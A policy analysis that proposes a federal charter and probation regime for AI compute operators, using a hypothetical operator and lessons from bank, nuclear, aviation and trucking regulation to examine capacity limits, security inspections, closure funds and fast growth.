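Larkfield would file a quarterly schedule showing how many chips it planned to switch on, where, for which customers and for what uses. The examiner could begin with the power supply:

$$\frac{100\text{ megawatts}}{50{,}000\text{ chips}} = 2\text{ kilowatts per chip}$$

That is about right for Nvidia's GB300 chips, but it leaves nothing for cooling. If cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent, Larkfield needs 120 megawatts from the grid. With only 100, it could run about 42,000 chips. The examiner could compare the plan with the utility contract and the chip orders, and later with the electricity meter.

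The finances are also easy to test. If the AI developer left, Larkfield's revenue would fall to $200 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the interest on its debt would also be $200 million, leaving nothing for electricity or staff. The OCC asks founders for an alternative strategy in case their forecasts are wrong, and Larkfield would have to explain in its strategy how quickly it could find another customer and at what price.

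The cluster's uses are harder to check. Operators can probably tell training from other work, but Heim and colleagues point out that operators can't currently confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. An examiner could therefore check a forecast that 70 percent of the work will be training, but not a promise that all of it will be medical research.

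The location given in an application may cover only part of a larger system. Guo and Tomlinson point out that Microsoft connects distant data centres so that they can train a model together. Larkfield should therefore have to declare any high-speed links to other clusters. Otherwise, it could describe one large cluster as several small ones.

This part of the bank review translates well for capacity and finances, and poorly for what customers do with the chips.

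### Managers and owners

Larkfield would file career histories for its chief executive, its head of security and the person responsible for export rules. It would also name its main owners and disclose past breaches, export violations and bankruptcies at companies they had run. An examiner could confirm most of this with former employers, courts and other agencies.

Competence is harder to judge. A bank's chief executive may have run similar banks for decades, but few people have run a site with 50,000 AI chips, and fewer still have defended one against a foreign intelligence service. Experience at a hyperscaler or in government security work would be useful evidence, but if the regulator required it, those employers would in effect decide who could start a neocloud.

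Junior staff need checking too, since a technician with the right access could steal a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, ranks jobs in five levels by their access to protected models and critical systems. The lowest level involves only baseline checks, while the top two add interviews with the employee and referees. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A regulator could at least arrange that help for the few jobs with the most access.

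The rules on bank ownership fit compute operators better. When the same people control an American bank and a foreign one, the OCC asks who supervises the foreign bank and how its activities could affect the American one. The same questions would be sensible for an owner of Larkfield who also controlled a cloud company abroad.

Federal law also limits a bank's dealings with companies in its own group. Loans and similar transactions with one affiliate generally can't exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital, and most dealings must be on market terms. If Larkfield's main customer also controlled it, a similar limit would cap the customer's unpaid bills at $100 million, or about 45 days of its payments. This would stop the customer from using Larkfield for cheap credit.

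### Inspecting the site before customers arrive

Examiners visit a new bank at least two weeks before it opens. For a data centre, that would be too late to find a basic fault in the walls. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that companies can't add at short notice and must plan years ahead. Larkfield would therefore need one review before construction and another once the machines were installed.

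"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. It is meant to withstand attacks comparable to those 1,000 experts could mount, working for years with up to $1 billion and a government's support. Many of the physical requirements in the draft are easy to inspect. The protected area must have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no windows except where safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

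The draft also calls for a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the area that holds a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters might take up 2 terabytes. If the outgoing link could carry only 1 megabit per second, copying the model would take about six months:

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}\times 8}{10^{6}\text{ bits per second}} = 1.6\times10^{7}\text{ seconds} \approx 185\text{ days}$$

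Transferring 2 terabytes of data would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centres. An examiner could measure the transfer time in an afternoon without seeing any customer files.

The full SL5 draft would be the wrong test for most operators, though. It requires a network with no outside connections, so an ordinary cloud company's customers couldn't reach the machines they rent. Larkfield also couldn't meet every requirement by spending more. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips lack some of the necessary protections, such as safeguards against physical attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a specialised design for running trained models at SL5, with links that carry data in only one direction.

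The NIST draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a better starting point for shared clusters. They warn that a chip's memory may still hold traces of one customer's work when the next starts using it. They also describe weaknesses in the small processors that let administrators control servers remotely, even when the main operating system is off. But they cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, staff and suppliers to other work. A regulator would have to combine their draft with something like the physical rules in the SL5 draft.

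Existing certificates would be of limited use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that common standards, including SOC 2, were not designed for AI training. Traditional defences monitor traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but a training cluster also moves huge amounts of data between chips, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. The European standards body ETSI has published more relevant requirements. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, these include separating customers who share chips and keeping secure logs for later investigation.

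From these documents, a regulator could put together an inspection like this one:

| What to test | How an examiner could test it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, doors and shielding | Check the plans, then walk through the building | Before and after construction |
| Limit on outgoing data | Send a large test file and time it | Machines on, no customers |
| Separation of customers | Pose as two customers and look for traces of one's work in the other's memory | Machines on, no customers |
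| Remote administration | Try to reach the control network from a customer's machine | Machines on, no customers |
| Logs | Do something forbidden and see whether the log records it | Machines on, then repeatedly |

Most of these tests need working machines, so the regulator should withhold permission to serve customers, not permission to switch on the power.

A good result would also go out of date quickly. Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that capture only one moment, since AI systems change constantly, and they recommend automated logging instead. They also note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily or hourly. A cluster that passed in March could have thousands of replacement parts and several software updates by September.

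An independent examiner, whose salary doesn't depend on the site opening, would have to inspect the facility. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits it, which is reasonable for a voluntary standard but not enough for a charter.

The regulator would also have to decide how much security to require. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research group IAPS, recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and later rises to a level that could stop sophisticated state attackers. Larkfield could probably meet the early version. A charter that required SL5 from the start would keep out nearly everyone.

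### Changes that need permission

A new bank needs the OCC's written non-objection before it departs significantly from its plan. For Larkfield, the regulator could list the important changes in advance. The thresholds here are invented.

| Change | When Larkfield must ask first | How an examiner could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tenant | Before its first customer with a frontier model, or its first foreign customer | Contracts and billing records |
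| Owner | Before anyone acquires 10 percent of the shares, or lenders take over the chips | Share register and loan documents |
| Location | Before chips leave the site, or a fast link connects it to another cluster | Serial numbers and network maps |
| Capacity | Before it exceeds the plan by 10 percent | Electricity meter and chip count |

No general law requires compute operators to give notice of a change of owner, as banks must, so their charter would have to cover such changes. The tenant rule would be the hardest to enforce, because an approved customer could quietly let someone else use the machines it rents.

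A cluster's capacity would be simpler to regulate than a bank's size. A bank can grow because more customers turn up than it expected, but a cluster grows only when someone decides to buy and install more chips, so it would be fair to require Larkfield to ask before adding any.

The regulator would have to measure computing speed as well as power. If Larkfield's 50,000 chips were GB300s, they could perform about 1.25 × 10^20 operations per second. Replacing them with chips that were twice as fast but used the same amount of electricity would double Larkfield's capacity without changing its metered power use.

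### Why a capital ratio says so little

Larkfield would easily meet the 8 percent minimum ratio of capital to assets for a new bank. Its owners have put in $1 billion toward $3 billion of assets, a ratio of 33 percent. The minimum would hardly slow its growth, because at 8 percent the same capital would support $12.5 billion of assets, or more than 200,000 chips at Larkfield's prices.

The ratio would still be of some use to Larkfield's creditors. If the chips lost more than a third of their value, the owners would lose their entire investment, and customers who had paid in advance might not get all their money back. A regulator could reasonably ask for more capital if chip prices looked unstable.

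But an operator with 100 chips could have the same model stolen as Larkfield, because the 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of fewer than ten GB300s. The stolen copy would be equally dangerous, yet an 8 percent ratio would require about $240 million of capital from Larkfield and $480,000 from the small operator. A bank's possible losses and required capital both grow with its loans, but a cluster's worst harm depends mostly on what customers store there.

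### Money for an orderly closure

Financial assurance is money, insurance or a guarantee that pays for a safe shutdown if the operator can't. American nuclear plants are a useful model because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires their owners to plan decades ahead for the cost of closing them.

The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets a minimum by formula. For a pressurised-water reactor, a common type, with a thermal power of P megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is:

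$$75 + 0.0088P$$

The minimum decommissioning funding is $105 million at 3,400 megawatts or more. Owners must adjust the figure every year, weighting labour costs at 65 percent, energy at 13 percent and waste burial at 22 percent. By the end of 2024, the minimum for each of the four reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had reached $549 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*.

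The system appears to be in good shape. In *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, Kock (2026) reported that the funds of 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, with no shortfalls. But Kock cautioned that the formula gives only the bulk of the actual cost of closing a plant. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the owner's site-specific estimate for one reactor was $921 million, while the formula gave $550 million for the reactor next to it.

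The decommissioning funds for the newest reactors, Vogtle 3 and Vogtle 4, held only $39 million and $24 million, or 7 and 4 percent of the minimum. The NRC can accept this because both reactors should run until the 2060s. An owner can rely entirely on gradual saving only if it recovers the cost through regulated electricity prices or a charge that customers can't avoid. Larkfield has neither, and its chips may be obsolete in five years, so it should provide the full amount before it opens.

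For now, an estimate of closing costs for each site would be better than a formula, since hardly any clusters have closed. Nuclear plants licensed under the newer rules in eCFR's *Financial assurance for decommissioning* already use this method, and an applicant must certify that the financial assurance is in place before it receives an operating licence. For sites that store spent nuclear fuel, the regulation's text on FindLaw requires the estimate to cover an independent contractor's price for all the work, plus a contingency. This is a sensible standard because a bankrupt company's own staff may have left.

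Suppose a contractor needed 90 days to return customers' data, erase the machines and hand over the site. Electricity at full load would cost about $15 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Rent might add $39 million, staff $16 million, and moving and erasing data $10 million. With a 25 percent contingency, the total would be:

$$(15 + 39 + 16 + 10) \times 1.25 = \$100\text{ million}$$

That is 5 percent of Larkfield's debt, or about five weeks of revenue, which the company could probably afford. A larger site would need a larger sum, so this requirement at least grows with the business.

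The NRC's safeguards for the money are worth copying too. An owner that pays in advance must keep the fund in a separate account outside its control. If it buys a guarantee from an insurer or bank instead, the guarantee must renew automatically unless the issuer gives at least 90 days' notice. If the owner then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the issuer must pay the full amount before the cover ends. An insurer therefore can't leave the costs uncovered by cancelling when a company gets into trouble.

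Customers can also provide the assurance through a contract that requires them to pay even if the reactor isn't running. Larkfield's main customer might accept such a contract because its own models would be on the machines during a shutdown.

As well as money, an orderly closure would require a law that let the regulator or its contractor run the site for those 90 days, much as the FDIC can take over a failed bank. Without such a law, a contractor with $100 million might have no right to enter the building, and lenders might want to sell the chips before anyone had erased them.

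### Liability insurance

A regulator might also require liability insurance, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for rocket launches, because closure funds don't compensate outsiders for harm. Under the FAA's rules in the eCFR, a licensee must show before a launch that it can pay for the damage the launch might cause, and the agency sets the amount for each licence.

The FAA bases the amount of insurance it requires from launch operators on the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that is reasonably likely. For harm to the public, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) counted losses with a probability of at least one in ten million. An advisory committee has recommended that the FAA raise this threshold to one in a million, which would exclude more rare accidents. The required insurance for harm to the public can't exceed $500 million, according to a copy of the law on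 CustomsMobile.

The FAA can estimate these losses from a rocket's path and the number of people beneath it. Nobody has comparable figures for a stolen AI model. An insurer would have to guess how likely a theft was and what a thief would do with the model. A victim might never prove which cluster the model came from. Many cyber insurance policies also exclude attacks by governments, which worry model developers most. Insurance would work better for outages and lost customer data, where claims are more ordinary.

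The nuclear industry goes further by sharing the cost of a very large accident. Owners carry $500 million of private insurance for harm outside the plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If that isn't enough, each of the 95 covered reactors can owe up to $158 million, as CRS (2025), the research service of Congress, explains:

$$\$0.5\text{ billion} + 95 \times \$0.158\text{ billion} \approx \$15.5\text{ billion}$$

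A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to more than $16 billion. If 25 large compute operators each promised $100 million, the pool would hold $2.5 billion, and each operator would have good reason to complain about a careless competitor.

The weakness is that members pay most of the money only after an accident, when some may not have it. Subsidiaries with little money of their own are a particular risk. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report from Congress's audit agency, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parents aren't normally responsible for their debts. Larkfield's chip-owning subsidiary would raise the same concern, so its parent should have to guarantee the subsidiary's payment.

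### A direct limit on capacity

If capital won't limit growth, the regulator can limit it directly. Larkfield could start with 10,000 chips and switch on the rest in stages as it passed inspections. This would limit how much computing power a dangerous customer could rent, and how many customers would suffer if the company failed. An examiner could enforce the limit by counting the chips and reading the electricity meter.

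The limit would be expensive if Larkfield had already bought all its chips. The other 40,000 would have cost $2.4 billion, and over a five-year life they would lose about $40 million in value each month they sat idle. The regulator should therefore set the stages before Larkfield orders its chips, and carry out inspections on schedule.

A capacity limit would do little to prevent theft, since a single rack can hold a frontier model. Restricting what Larkfield may store would work better. The regulator could let a new operator with ordinary security rent chips to film studios and drug companies, but require it to pass the harder tests before any customer put a frontier model on its cluster. Since the operator might see only encrypted files, the rule would have to bind the developer as well.

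## Can probation keep up with firms that grow this fast?

A bank regulator's timetable is too slow for the fastest compute operators, which can build a cluster in about the time it takes to review an application. A regulator could probably keep pace by approving stages of growth in advance and restarting probation when a company changes a lot. But when airline and trucking regulators tried to watch fast-growing newcomers closely, some companies grew too fast for inspectors to keep up or avoided them by changing names.

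### Construction time against review time

The best-known fast build is Colossus, xAI's first cluster in Memphis. Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that its 100,000 H100 chips were running and that the build had taken 122 days, Fortune (2024) reported. Others had told xAI to allow 24 months, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The OCC's target for a first decision on a new bank is 120 days. If xAI had applied to a regulator working at that speed on the day the build began, it would have received a first decision just as the cluster was ready.

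xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres from permits and satellite images, dates the doubling to February 2025, about 168 days after Musk's announcement. xAI may have started counting later, when work on the second half began.

A new bank can take about 22 months to go from a complete application to opening. If xAI had applied on the same schedule when it started building in May 2024, and had taken the full 22 months, it would have opened in March 2026. By then, Epoch estimates, it had the equivalent of about 560,000 H100s at two sites, more than five times what it started with.

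Most builders are slower than xAI. Its second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other companies took around 15 months to build comparable clusters, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years, including forecasts for unfinished sites. Getting electricity can take longer. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the national average wait for power is four years.

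| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OCC's target for a first decision on a bank | 120 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | 122 days |
| xAI's second site, to 200 megawatts | 6 months |
| Comparable clusters | About 15 months |
| New bank, complete application to opening | Up to 22 months |
| Large data centre, construction start to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Bank probation | About 3 years |
| Average wait for power | 4 years |

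A charter need not delay badly needed computing power, though critics would say that it does. A company that is waiting four years for electricity can go through a 120-day review during the wait. Even a review that starts when the data centre's roof is finished might end in time, because Epoch AI assumes, when it has no better evidence, that another 150 days pass before the first machines run.

The objection is stronger for companies that avoid the queue by generating their own power. Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant for its data centre in Abilene and received its permit six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months. A review that had to end before construction began would have delayed a builder like this by several months.

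Delay is most expensive once the chips have arrived. If a regulator began a four-month review only after installation, the $3 billion of equipment owned by Larkfield, a hypothetical operator, would lose about $200 million in value while it sat idle.

But the Abilene project shows why a regulator might want to look closely at a fast builder. Crusoe had never built a large data centre before, and during the site's first winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took it offline for days at a time. A new bank gets its first on-site visit within six months of opening, and a visit to Abilene on the same schedule would have come at about the right time to catch these problems.

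### Three years is several generations of chips

Nvidia now brings out new AI chips roughly every year, so an operator on a three-year probation could finish it with machines that did not exist when the regulator approved its plan. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled only every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Over three years, those rates would give:

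$$2^{36/7} \approx 35 \qquad 2^{36/10} \approx 12$$

The largest site would have 35 times the computing power but use only 12 times the electricity. The records belong to different companies' sites, so they don't show how fast any one operator grows. But they suggest how much growth could go unnoticed if only electricity use were measured.

### A new request every quarter

As an illustration, take an operator that starts with 50 megawatts and doubles every nine months. It doubles four times in three years:

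$$50 \times 2^{36/9} = 800\text{ megawatts}$$

Suppose it needs consent for each 25 percent increase. The time between requests is:

$$9 \times \log_2 1.25 \approx 2.9\text{ months}$$

The operator would therefore file a new request every quarter, or about a dozen during its probation. If the regulator's workload meant that each review took 120 days, the operator would be ready for the next step before it had permission for the previous one. If it could request only one step at a time, it would reach about 370 megawatts after three years instead of 800, even if the regulator approved every request.

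Equal percentages also treat small and large expansions alike. The first 25 percent step adds 12.5 megawatts, while the last one before 800 megawatts adds 160, more than three times the size of the original company. If 30 operators grew at this rate, the regulator would receive more than 120 requests a year, and most of its staff might be busy with small ones.

### Approving the growth path in advance

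The regulator could instead approve the operator's whole growth schedule at the start, with inspections before the operator passes 100, 200, 400 and 800 megawatts. The operator would not need further approval as long as it stayed within 10 percent of the schedule and passed each inspection. One application and four inspections, on dates known in advance, would replace a dozen requests.

The regulator would lose some control in return. It would be judging an 800-megawatt company when it had seen only a 50-megawatt one. It would also find it harder to say no later, because once a growth path is approved, the regulator has to find a reason to stop the operator, which no longer has to show before each step that it is ready to grow. By then the operator may have borrowed billions of dollars and ordered its chips, and a regulator might hesitate to block the step from 400 to 800 megawatts if that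 would bankrupt the company.

One compromise would be to give firm approval only for the next 18 months and treat the rest of the path as a forecast. Lenders would then know which expansion depended on future inspections. The approval should cover computing power as well as megawatts. If the operator's chips improved as fast as those at the record sites, its computing power would grow about 47-fold while its electricity use grew 16-fold.

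### ValuJet's inspectors fell behind

The American airline ValuJet grew too fast for its regulators to keep up. A new US airline needs approval from the Department of Transportation, which assesses its managers, finances and willingness to follow the rules, and from the FAA, which checks its manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff. ValuJet passed both reviews and began flying in October 1993 with 2 aircraft. About two years later it had 47, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996). Its fleet had doubled about every five months, faster than the compute operator in the illustration grew.

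The FAA's local office in Atlanta asked for more inspectors to handle this growth. Headquarters refused because its staffing model showed that the office had enough people. The office's manager testified that the model did not account for how fast an airline was growing, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). By August 1995, ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the FAA's principal operations inspector had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time on flight checks. The inspector said he had no right to ask the airline to slow down while it was meeting every requirement.

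A compute regulator could end up in the same position if it approved a growth path without keeping the power to pause it.

In February 1996, after several accidents and incidents at ValuJet, a report from FAA headquarters suggested considering whether the airline should be recertified. The FAA's Atlanta office did not see the report until after the crash. The FAA also began a 120-day special inspection. On February 29, it told ValuJet that the airline did not seem to have a structure to handle its growth. Lopez reported in Flight International that the FAA required ValuJet to get approval before adding aircraft or routes. ValuJet reduced the number of aircraft it planned to add that year to 14, from 18 to 24. Neither the FAA nor ValuJet made the restriction public.

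Ten weeks later, on May 11, a ValuJet jet caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had shipped improperly packed oxygen generators as cargo. The NTSB blamed SabreTech, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. It did not list rapid growth as a probable cause, so the crash does not prove that growth makes airlines dangerous.

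FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but none of the FAA's principal maintenance inspectors for the airline had completed an inspection of SabreTech's facility. One started an inspection in January 1996 but was called away after a few hours. A limit on new aircraft could do nothing about a fault at a contractor the airline already used. Similarly, a compute regulator could limit an operator to 100 megawatts and still miss a weakness at the company that maintains the operator's servers.

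ValuJet agreed to stop flying in June, when it had 51 aircraft. It resumed on September 30 under a plan that allowed it up to nine aircraft at first and up to six more within days. In effect, the FAA restarted the airline's probation with a smaller fleet.

### Were new airlines less safe?

GAO compared airlines in their first five years with older ones, using all the accidents, incidents and enforcement actions from 1990 to 1994 that it could match to an airline. Incidents, such as engine malfunctions, are less serious than accidents.

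| Per 100,000 departures | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Accidents, large aircraft | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Accidents, commuter airlines | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Enforcement actions | 14.8 | 7.3 |

The high accident rate for new airlines with large aircraft, 1.35 per 100,000 departures, is based on only four accidents in about 296,000 departures in those years. The incident figures are more reliable because new airlines had 176 incidents, although about half of those airlines had none.

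New airlines ran into trouble early. In their first year, new commuter airlines had incidents at about the same rate as established ones. By the third year their rate was twice as high, and then it fell. For large aircraft, new airlines' incident rate more than tripled between the first year and the second. FAA officials were not sure why, but suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. New banks, by contrast, mostly fail after their first three years. A compute operator could run into trouble both early and late.

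GAO also found no clear link between an airline's problems and how often the FAA inspected it. Through 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, yet the FAA inspected it about a third as often per departure. A schedule that gives each company a fixed number of inspections will produce this kind of low inspection rate when one company grows much faster than the rest.

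After the crash, an FAA task force recommended closer surveillance of new airlines for at least five years. Flight International reported that the plan would also control their growth. The task force's leaders expected most of its 31 recommendations to take three to six months. Almost 18 months later, only nine were complete, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998). The five-year surveillance was not due until October 1999, and the measures on growth were also unfinished. ValuJet had taken not much longer than those 18 months to grow from 2 aircraft to 47.

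Strict control of new airlines would also have cost travellers money. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation estimated in the 1990s that new airlines saved travellers about $4 billion a year. New compute operators may bring similar savings if they force hyperscalers to cut prices.

### Probation for truckers

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) puts new truck and bus companies on probation for 18 months, monitoring them through roadside inspections and a safety audit of each one. A company that passes the audit and operates safely receives permanent authority, according to FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Program*.

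The companies that pass are still more dangerous than their older competitors. FMCSA compared about 174,000 companies that completed the programme between 2015 and 2020 with older companies of similar size. In the two years after they finished, the newcomers had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for the older companies (Stowe, 2024, *New Entrant Training and Testing*). The newcomers also had 1.9 times as many fatal crashes.

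Those figures show that passing an 18-month probation doesn't make a company as safe as an experienced one. They don't show that the programme is useless, because newcomers' crash rate might have been even higher without it and, as with banks, there is no group of newcomers that skipped it to compare them with. New companies' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6 percent in 2017 to 7.4 percent in 2022, though that could be partly because more companies entered the business.

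Training may help more than monitoring alone. In a Montana trial in 2005 and 2006, 221 new companies received half a day of individual training. They later had about 0.06 crashes per driver, compared with 0.11 at new companies without the training. A second Montana trial, from 2010 to 2012, taught groups of owners about safety and how to keep a business alive. The companies that took part had 0.067 crashes per driver, compared with 0.085 at untrained companies, a reduction of 21 percent. Stowe reports a reduction of nearly 30 percent, but the 26.87 percent in her footnote is how much higher the crash rate was at the untrained companies.

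Another reason the second trial is weaker evidence is that its results include only companies that also completed a practice audit, and those were probably the more careful ones. Still, the training takes only half a day, and a compute regulator could easily offer new operators a practice inspection before the real one.

In 2012, Congress told the Department of Transportation to create a written exam for new trucking companies. In 2024, Stowe said the agency was ten years late, and the exam was likely to be delayed again, according to FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse*. Trucking technology changes slowly enough that the delay did not make the exam obsolete, but a test of AI data centre security that arrived ten years late would cover hardware no longer in use.

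### Companies that come back under a new name

Some trucking and bus companies escape a bad record by closing and registering again as a new business. Regulators call them chameleon carriers. GAO identified 20 likely cases among bus companies in 2009. In California, investigators found a new bus business in a shop that still had a banned company's brochures and business cards on the counter. Regulators had shut down the banned company for not paying a fine of about $5,000.

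FMCSA doesn't know how many chameleon carriers there are. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), it would have to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year to find out, and take legal action against some of them. It therefore checked only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of the roughly 66,000 annual applicants, according to Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

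GAO tried a cheaper method, searching for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older company that had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. It found 1,136 suspects in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. According to GAO figures in FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies*, crashes involving suspected chameleon carriers killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010. A match is only a reason to investigate, since two honest companies can share an address or a manager.

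### One company for each data centre

Compute operators often create a separate company for each data centre, usually for ordinary reasons. Lenders want a claim on particular chips, and partners may want to invest in one site but not another.

These arrangements could still defeat a charter, much as a chameleon carrier would. If probation applied only to companies above 100 megawatts, an operator could divide 800 megawatts among sixteen companies of 50 megawatts each to avoid it. If a serious breach put one company's licence at risk, its owners could move the staff and customers to another. An operator could also leave a company unused for three years and then present it as an established one.

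A regulator could prevent most of this by attaching the record to whoever controls the machines. Before approving a new site company, it would ask who owned it, who held the administrator passwords and where those people had worked before. It would count all the sites under the same control toward one total. A parent company's record would apply to its subsidiaries. Senior managers' records would count too, but a junior engineer shouldn't be penalised for a former employer's mistakes.

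Tracking large compute operators would be much easier than tracking trucking companies. A compute regulator would have perhaps a few dozen large applicants a year, compared with 66,000 in trucking. A trucking company can reopen under another name with the same few vehicles, but a large cluster stays in one building, with a power contract and thousands of chips with serial numbers. Small clusters would be harder to follow, since someone could move a few racks over a weekend.

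The same rule would protect honest companies. Without it, an experienced operator that created a new company for each site would have to serve a full probation at every site.

### Probation by age, size or event

Banks and truckers serve probation because they are new. This rule is simple to administer, but it fits compute operators badly. CoreWeave would have finished a three-year probation in 2023, before most of its growth. The illustrative operator would finish probation at 800 megawatts, after only a few months near that size.

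Probation based on size would start when an operator passed a threshold, and would concentrate inspectors on the largest clusters. But with a threshold of 100 megawatts, the operator in the example would go unsupervised for its first nine months, when its staff had the least experience. Size is also a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a small cluster can hold a valuable model. And since large operators rarely shrink, probation based on size would tend to become permanent supervision.

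A third option is to restart probation after certain events, such as a tenfold expansion, a new owner or a new kind of customer. The FAA has long recognised that such changes can matter. Many of the airlines it chose for in-depth inspection in the 1980s had recently expanded their routes or fleets or introduced new types of aircraft, GAO reported in 1986. At its average growth rate, ValuJet would have reached ten times its original size around April 1995, about a year before the crash. Restarting probation then might have led the FAA to review the airline's contractors, but only if it had had enough inspectors.

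xAI built Colossus for its own models, but by June 2026 Epoch listed Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user. With this new kind of customer, a careless operator could let a break-in expose another company's model. A rule based on size would not have covered this change, because serving a new customer didn't require more chips.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Illustrative operator |
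|---|---|---|---|
| Age, three years | Easy to apply | Ends whatever the company has become | Leaves at 800 megawatts |
| Size, 100 megawatts | Covers the largest clusters | Misses the first months and small sites | Enters after 9 months |
| Event, tenfold growth | Follows real changes | Depends on choosing the right events | Restarts after 30 months |

Tenfold growth is probably too large to be the only trigger for restarting probation. The illustrative operator would not reach it for about 30 months, when it would have 500 megawatts. A fourfold trigger would restart probation after 18 months and again after 36. But if each restart lasted three years, a company growing at this rate would never leave probation, so the prospect of leaving would give it little reason to behave well. A restarted probation could instead end once the operator had passed two inspections at its new size.

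The best design probably combines an initial probation for every new operator with shorter probations after certain later events. The regulator should publish the list of these events in advance, so that an operator negotiating with a new customer knows whether the deal would trigger a review.

### Would hyperscalers get a free pass?

If only newcomers had to serve probation, a developer in a hurry might prefer to rent from Amazon or Microsoft, which could add capacity without waiting. Restarting probation after tenfold growth wouldn't remove that advantage, because a company as large as Amazon is unlikely to grow tenfold in a few years.

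The hyperscalers also build many of the largest clusters. On Epoch's list, data centres set or extended the record for computing capacity nine times between August 2024 and May 2026. xAI did so twice, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta accounted for the other seven. A probation for young companies would therefore have missed most of the record-setting sites.

A fairer rule would require an inspection before any very large new site opened, whoever owned it. Hyperscalers would skip the review of their managers and finances, because a regulator could judge those from their record, but they would have to pass the same tests of physical security, networks and customer separation. They can afford the inspections more easily than neoclouds can, so they would keep some of their advantage.

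### When probation ends

New truckers' crash rates and new banks' failures both suggest that risk can stay high after probation ends. A longer probation would cover more of the risky period but make entry less attractive, as bankers complained when the FDIC extended probation for new banks to seven years.

The OCC releases a bank from probation only when its performance is stable, which would suit compute operators better than a fixed end date. An operator might have to show a year of clean inspections, a settled security team and enough signed contracts to cover its debts. Even then, its first big contracts could expire two years later and leave it short of money. The regulator should therefore make some duties permanent, such as reporting breaches and keeping money set aside for an orderly closure.

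### Would operators build abroad instead?

The whole industry could not easily leave the United States, because few other countries have enough electricity. Thirty gigawatts of data centres would use about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. China is the main exception, and American export controls limit the chips an operator could use there.

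A single operator could move much more easily. Many countries could supply 800 megawatts, and large sites abroad already exist. Epoch estimates that one in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by January 2026. Companies are planning gigawatt-scale sites in states such as Texas partly because there is less red tape, according to Epoch. A federal charter would apply in every state, so an operator could not avoid it by moving to Texas but might be able to by moving to Malaysia.

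Export licences would cover some of the operators that moved abroad, since many foreign data centres need American permission to receive advanced chips. Congress could also require American developers to keep their most capable models only in clusters that had passed inspection, in any country. An operator in Malaysia that wanted those developers as customers would then have to admit the same inspectors. An operator that rented only to foreign companies would escape the charter, and the United States would have to rely on its export controls and on the host government.
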